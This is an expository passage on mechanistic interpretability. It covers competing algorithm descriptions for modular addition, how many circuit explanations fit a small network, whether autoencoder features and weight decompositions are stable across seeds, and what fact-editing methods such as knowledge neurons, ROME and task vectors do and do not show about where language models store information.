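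Breiman's regressions are different models, though, and once someone picks one, its coefficients are settled. The closest parallel is a set of networks that learn different methods from the same data. Researchers have studied this with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. The first method they found in a trained network, now called the Clock, places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

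In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition with 59 numbers and reported that some used another method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, and doubling that gives 30 degrees again. This needs only the equivalent of an absolute value, which ReLUs can easily compute, whereas the Clock needs multiplication. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network was right on 32.8 per cent of sums with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

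Under Pizza, the score for the correct answer should also depend on how far apart the two numbers are, because a midpoint near the centre gives a weak signal, whereas under the Clock the distance should not matter. In a network whose attention was fixed, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each of the main circles, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on distance. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several imperfect copies of Pizza side by side.

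McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different these networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe the Clock and Pizza as two versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one candidate all the groups share. They compare the Clock and Pizza to a single search algorithm implemented with different data structures.

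Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to groups of neurons in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc, which is the shape that adding two points on a circle produces.

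The two networks still differ. On a scale where 0 means that the score for the correct answer depends only on the distance between the numbers, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other. The networks can share a disc at one stage and still use it differently afterwards. Researchers have advanced the dispute by taking measurements on the same networks, which would be hard to explain if the choice of description were only a matter of taste.

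### Counting the explanations of one network

The more direct test is to count the explanations that fit one trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

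"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a function with four possible inputs.

A neuron can have several readings because its activation has more than two values. In the two-neuron network, h2 is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any value above 0 counts as "yes", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The AND reading fails in this network because h1 already computes AND and the output also depends on whether any input is on. In a larger network with spare neurons, another neuron may supply that information, and both readings then work. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore be crude versions of a single better one, such as "this neuron counts the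 active inputs".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement each step. They tested each match by replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons. This result is more troubling than the count of circuits because the test intervenes on the intact network instead of measuring what a fragment could do alone.

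Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by the circuit search from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also have far more to do, so the two trends suggest opposite predictions for them, and neither is a safe basis for a forecast.

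Choosing the smallest explanation would still have left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. They suggest stricter standards, including that an explanation should include a justification for whatever it leaves out. Another strict standard is that unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination, which would exclude many circuits that merely work in isolation.

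### Whether repeated runs find the same parts

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can test a method by running it from several random starting points, called seeds. If the method finds parts that really exist in the model, the runs should agree.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn only some of the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of networks trained to solve physics equations, treating low agreement as a sign of different but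 equally valid decompositions.

However, an average can hide a group of features that reappear in nearly every run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Two features matched if the angle between their directions was less than about 46 degrees. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were more often about fragments of words or punctuation.

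The unstable features changed from run to run, but they were not random, because together they filled nearly the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in independent directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane is real, like the matrix that passes on u and v in every mixture, but the data do not determine one set of directions within it. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a language model.

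Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older type had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reproduced the activations less accurately, so a more consistent method can describe the model less well.

The evidence for weights is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model four times, allowing between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run. The number that ever became active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, even though the number available grew eightfold. Their main run had about 10,000 active subcomponents, but by a different definition of active. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features rose almost in step with the size of the dictionary. The stable subcomponent count suggests that the number of subcomponents depends on something in the network rather than on the size the researchers chose.

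But equal numbers do not make equal parts. For each subcomponent, the researchers found the most similar one from a run with another seed. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averaged the results:

| What the runs have in common | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
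| Directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the comparison is strict. The similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of their reading directions times the similarity of their writing directions, so a pair that scores 0.7 on both scores only 0.49 overall. Still, 0.28 corresponds to reading directions about 58 degrees apart and writing directions equally far apart. The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but far less than they would if each had found the same 7,000 parts.

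The low similarity also weakens another result in favour of the method. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent of features for a pair of transcoders. This suggests that larger runs do not split subcomponents into narrower ones, but a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit.

The agreement of 0.81 between runs of ordinary transcoders doesn't show that they are more faithful. All the runs have to reproduce the same activations, which makes them more likely to agree, and a method can make the same mistake each time. A cross-layer transcoder that skips from Copenhagen to Danish would be no more faithful if it did so with every seed. Bushnaq and colleagues regard agreement as desirable but less important than faithfulness. They think it quite possible that a network has many equally good sets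 of mechanisms rather than a single correct one.

### Telling harmless variety from arbitrariness

Several descriptions of the same thing can all be true. Physicists can describe a pendulum with forces, or with either of two formulations based on energy, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. Méloux and colleagues point out that the two energy formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Some philosophers of science accept such pluralism in general, and a pragmatist would ask only whether an explanation helps people predict or control the network. On this view, the wish for a single explanation comes from human psychology, and researchers can do without one.

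This reply works well for swapping, rescaling and rotation, because an exact rule converts each version into the others. It also works for splits A and B of the small matrix, because anyone who knows one can calculate the other and can use either to predict the effect of any edit correctly. Split A merely makes it easier to describe removing French, while split B makes it easier to describe removing what u and v share.

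It works less well when two descriptions disagree about something testable. The two rules that fitted Drori's pronoun sentences gave different answers when both names had the same gender, so they could not both describe the model. Explanations that agree on all available tests might still disagree on the next one, and the 45,543 readings of a network with four inputs show how few explanations a small set of tests can rule out.

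Testing a method on a random network can reveal a different failure, in which the structure comes from the method rather than the network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the network, and stability across seeds is better evidence, at least for activations.

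The same checks would help interpret the 0.28 for subcomponents. If different runs have a stable core, or if their unmatched subcomponents fill the same region of the space of possible weights, then the differences between runs are probably harmless, and a reader should label the region rather than the individual subcomponents in it. One could also translate an edit from one run's subcomponents into another's and see whether both descriptions predict the same change in the model. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong, even if its subcomponents closely match human concepts.

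## Whether reading weights lets one predict and change behaviour

Anyone who raises the coefficient of area in the price formula can work out the effect on every flat beforehand. Reading a network's weights would match this if it let someone predict how an edit will affect every output, including those the edit isn't meant to change. Researchers have tried this mostly on stored facts, such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", because it is easy to check whether the edit worked.

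### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, for the neurons responsible for single facts. They raised each MLP neuron's activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value and added up the changes in the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons with high totals across many wordings of the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond to a particular phrase. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

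Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, for example from 0.50 to about 0.35. This result is partly built into the method, because the researchers selected neurons by adding up the small changes in probability as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, and that sum equals the effect of removing the neuron. Their test on text from the web is more independent of the selection. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both halves of a fact (with the answer blanked out), and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first half.

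Dai and colleagues also edited weights. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of its 768 outgoing weights to the token's list of numbers. To change Dublin to Rome, say, they would use

new outgoing weights = old outgoing weights − Dublin + 8 × Rome

where "Dublin" and "Rome" are the lists of numbers that represent those words. The new answer became the model's top choice for 34.4 per cent of facts. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

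They also made the model worse at predicting a whole category of facts by zeroing the outgoing weights of 20 neurons. Perplexity on people's birthplaces doubled, while perplexity on other kinds of facts rose by only 1 per cent. But the model predicted birthplaces poorly even before the change, with a perplexity of 1,450. Perplexity on people's citizenship, which the model predicted much better, rose from 28 to 38.

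These neurons are clearly more closely related to the facts than randomly chosen neurons are, but an edit that fails two times in three has a far less predictable effect than a change to a regression coefficient.

### The rank-one edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise garbles "Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle". The third repeats the second but restores one activation from the first. If the correct answer returns, that activation carried information about the fact.

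In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the last token of the name in one middle layer recovered 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs look up facts when the model processes the last token of a name.

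Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the matrix W that leads out of an MLP's neurons as a memory. The activations of the neurons at the end of a name are the key, k, and multiplying W by k gives the stored value. The edit has three steps:

1. Find k by averaging the neurons' activations over about 50 short texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer when v replaces the MLP's output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
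3. Change W so that k now produces v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a table, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together.

Suppose there are two neurons and one output, with W = (1, 0) and k = (1, 1). The stored value is then 1, and the new value should be 6. On other text, the first neuron is typically three times as active as the second, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

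C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1)

Λ = (6 − 1) / (1/9 + 1) = 4.5

new W = (1, 0) + 4.5 × (1/9, 1) = (1.5, 4.5)

The key (1, 1) now gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6. For another name with the key (3, 0), the value rises from 3 to 4.5. Adding 2.5 to both weights would also have given 6, but would have raised the other name's value to 10.5. The formula puts most of the change on the weight that other text uses least.

In a real model, v is a list of numbers, so the change to W is a rank-one matrix, like a subcomponent in parameter decomposition.

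Meng and colleagues tested their edit on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. These are some of their results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it after rewording | Still correct about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
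| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. On these measures, the edit changed the intended fact and little else.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues found that this held on average, since edits generalised best in the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, edited each at several layers, and compared the results.

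Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit, yet editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, the standard choice for this model, editing success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing result (−0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

The edit scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so that one layer probably accounts for much of the variation behind the 94.7 per cent figure. An editor could therefore choose almost any layer without looking for the fact first.

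Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that should depend more on where the fact is located, such as erasing or strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same garbled names as the tracing.

They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same list of numbers, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, since it may correctly show where the model carries information about a fact even if editing a different layer is a better way to change the answer.

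### What an edited model does with its new fact

Editing a model's weights can change its answer to one prompt without changing its answers to others that depend on the same fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the ROME editing method to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and that Rome is the capital of Italy. A person who learned of such a change would also know that Rome is the capital of Canada and that Ottawa no longer is. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain.

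Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, and they took this to mean that the model stores the two directions separately. If so, the edit may have correctly changed the content of the weights, and the mistake was to describe that content as "the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada". Niu and colleagues instead say that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which people can often describe in linguistic terms but which do not amount to knowledge.

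A less demanding test of an edit is whether the model can draw a simple conclusion from it. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on questions like this, compared with 90 per cent on simple rewordings.

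Niu and colleagues also applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for plural words such as "these" and "those", and another for singular ones. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "several" and "multiple" less likely, which the search had not used, as one would predict from the label "plural". But it made "scattered" less likely too, and that word can describe singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", although it appears more often with plurals. A label based on which words tend to occur together would have predicted this better than the grammatical concept. The edits were also weak, reversing at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word.

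Later methods have made fact editing more practical without settling these problems. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), ROME's successor MEMIT can change up to 10,000 facts in one model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that MEMIT and two newer methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, still make assumptions about how models store facts. An edit can also have few side effects simply because the neurons it targets do little. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which studied models that process images, found that suppressing the neurons chosen by an earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge but was less effective at removing the target knowledge.

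In their 2026 survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang and colleagues describe locating a component and then steering it. They classify weight editing as "targeted optimization", in which training adjusts only a chosen set of weights. This is a sensible way to limit an edit, but given the findings of Hase and colleagues, a successful edit is weak evidence that the chosen weights had held the information.

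### Adding and subtracting groups of weights

An editor can also work with all of a model's weights at once. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors, which are the differences between a model's weights after and before extra training on a task:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

edited weights = original weights + s × task vector

If training on legal documents moves one weight from 0.40 to 0.46, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.06. Adding the task vector to the original weights recreates the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it instead changes the weight to 0.34 and should make the model worse at legal text. People can also add together task vectors for different tasks, or train one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract one set of weights from the other. This subtraction cancels the changes that both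 copies share, such as those from the format of the training texts.

In a linear regression, this arithmetic is exact. Doubling a change to the coefficients doubles its effect on every prediction, and reversing the change reverses the effect. These rules can fail in a neural network. In the XOR network, for example, doubling a weight can change an output that stays the same when the weight is removed. Weight arithmetic is more reliable when the changes are small enough for the network to respond almost linearly.

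Like a regression coefficient, a task vector has a name and a roughly known effect. But the name comes from the training data, and people can use the vector without reading any of the weights.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) separate the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from its other weights by the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the weights in one direction raises the loss by 0.01 on each of 1,000 texts, and moving them in another raises it by 5 on one text and not at all on the other 999. The average rise is 0.01 for the first direction and 0.005 for the second, so the second looks flatter even though it is vital for one text, as one would expect of weights used for memorisation. Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that a compact set of weights underlies one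 broad class of a model's outputs.

Findings like these help predict what a network will do worse if someone removes a group of weights, but they do not explain how those weights produce the output.

### Changing every emoticon to a surprised face

Bushnaq and colleagues made the edit that depends most directly on reading weights, using the subcomponents of their small language model. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after a colon that begins an emoticon. Colons have many other uses, so the edit could not simply link the colon to "o".

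They found six subcomponents in the third of the model's four layers that respond to the first character of an emoticon and respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one, kept the direction it reads, and replaced the direction it writes with the direction that raises the score of "o" in the final matrix:

contribution before = reading × old write direction

contribution after = reading × (−α × direction of "o")

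The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. For example, if α = 3 and the reading is −2, the subcomponent adds 6 times the direction of "o". This calculation is close to reading a coefficient, but the last layer still processes the result, which can cause side effects.

To judge the edit, the researchers compared it with LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that training adds to an existing weight matrix. They trained adapters on either 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and otherwise to leave the model's predictions alone. They measured side effects by KL divergence, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon's start and on text in general. For a given probability of "o", the comparison came out as follows:

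| Adapter trained on | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Adapter better | Hand edit better |
| 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They describe the edit as the first interpretable technique they tried and expect that better ones exist. They see most promise where labelled examples are scarce or where people want to understand the edit.

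The researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples for the adapters, so the adapters in this comparison also benefited from the decomposition. The researchers also measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent is active, so an emoticon it missed would not have counted as a failure.

After the text "< u , v", the same model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues identified two subcomponents that contribute strongly to this prediction. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, and removing the other lowered it to 0.243. The first removal divided the odds of ">" by 6.4 and the second by 3.8. If the effects were independent, removing both would divide the odds by about 24 and leave a probability of 0.048, which is close to the measured value of 0.046.

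That is as regular as a logistic regression, but it comes from one prompt, and the agreement may be luck, since one of the two subcomponents acts partly through the other's inputs. The prediction also relies on the measured effects of two removals, not on the weights alone. The model is less predictable elsewhere. When the researchers searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, a 20-step search changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search changed it by 40.2.

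### What a successful edit proves about meaning

Suppose someone wants the price formula to predict 278,000 euros instead of 270,000 for the 80-square-metre flat in a 20-year-old building. Changing any of the three parameters will do it:

| Edit | Effect on this flat | Effect on a 40-square-metre flat in a 5-year-old building |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the intercept by 8,000 | +8,000 | +8,000 |
| Raise the coefficient of area by 100 | +8,000 | +4,000 |
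| Raise the coefficient of age by 400 | +8,000 | +2,000 |

All three edits succeed on the first flat, so we can't tell from that success what each parameter means. Their results differ only on the second flat.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had almost no effect. This difference looked like strong evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

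Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. The selected heads now did about as well as an edit that could use every head, but so did many of the random sets. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five each worked as well on their own as all the heads together, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence that a location represents the behaviour.

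An edit proves that the edited weights can influence the output. Whether it proves more than that depends on how its content was chosen. ROME searches for a value v that produces the new answer, so the edit could succeed even if the researchers were wrong about what the layer had stored. An adapter can change behaviour without any theory about the weights. People can also predict that removing a super weight will ruin a model, even though they cannot name a concept for that weight.

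Nor does a failed edit prove that a reading was wrong, since another part of the network may compensate for the change.

An edit is better evidence for a reading when the reading determines what the edit should be and predicts its effects on other inputs, and when similar edits in random places fail. The emoticon edit meets part of this standard. The researchers claimed that the subcomponent responds to the beginnings of emoticons, kept the direction it reads, and changed the model's predictions there as they intended. This supports their claim about when the subcomponent matters, but not any claim about what it originally contributed, because the edit replaced the direction it wrote. To test that, they could predict from the original direction which emoticon endings would become more likely if they doubled it, then double it and check.
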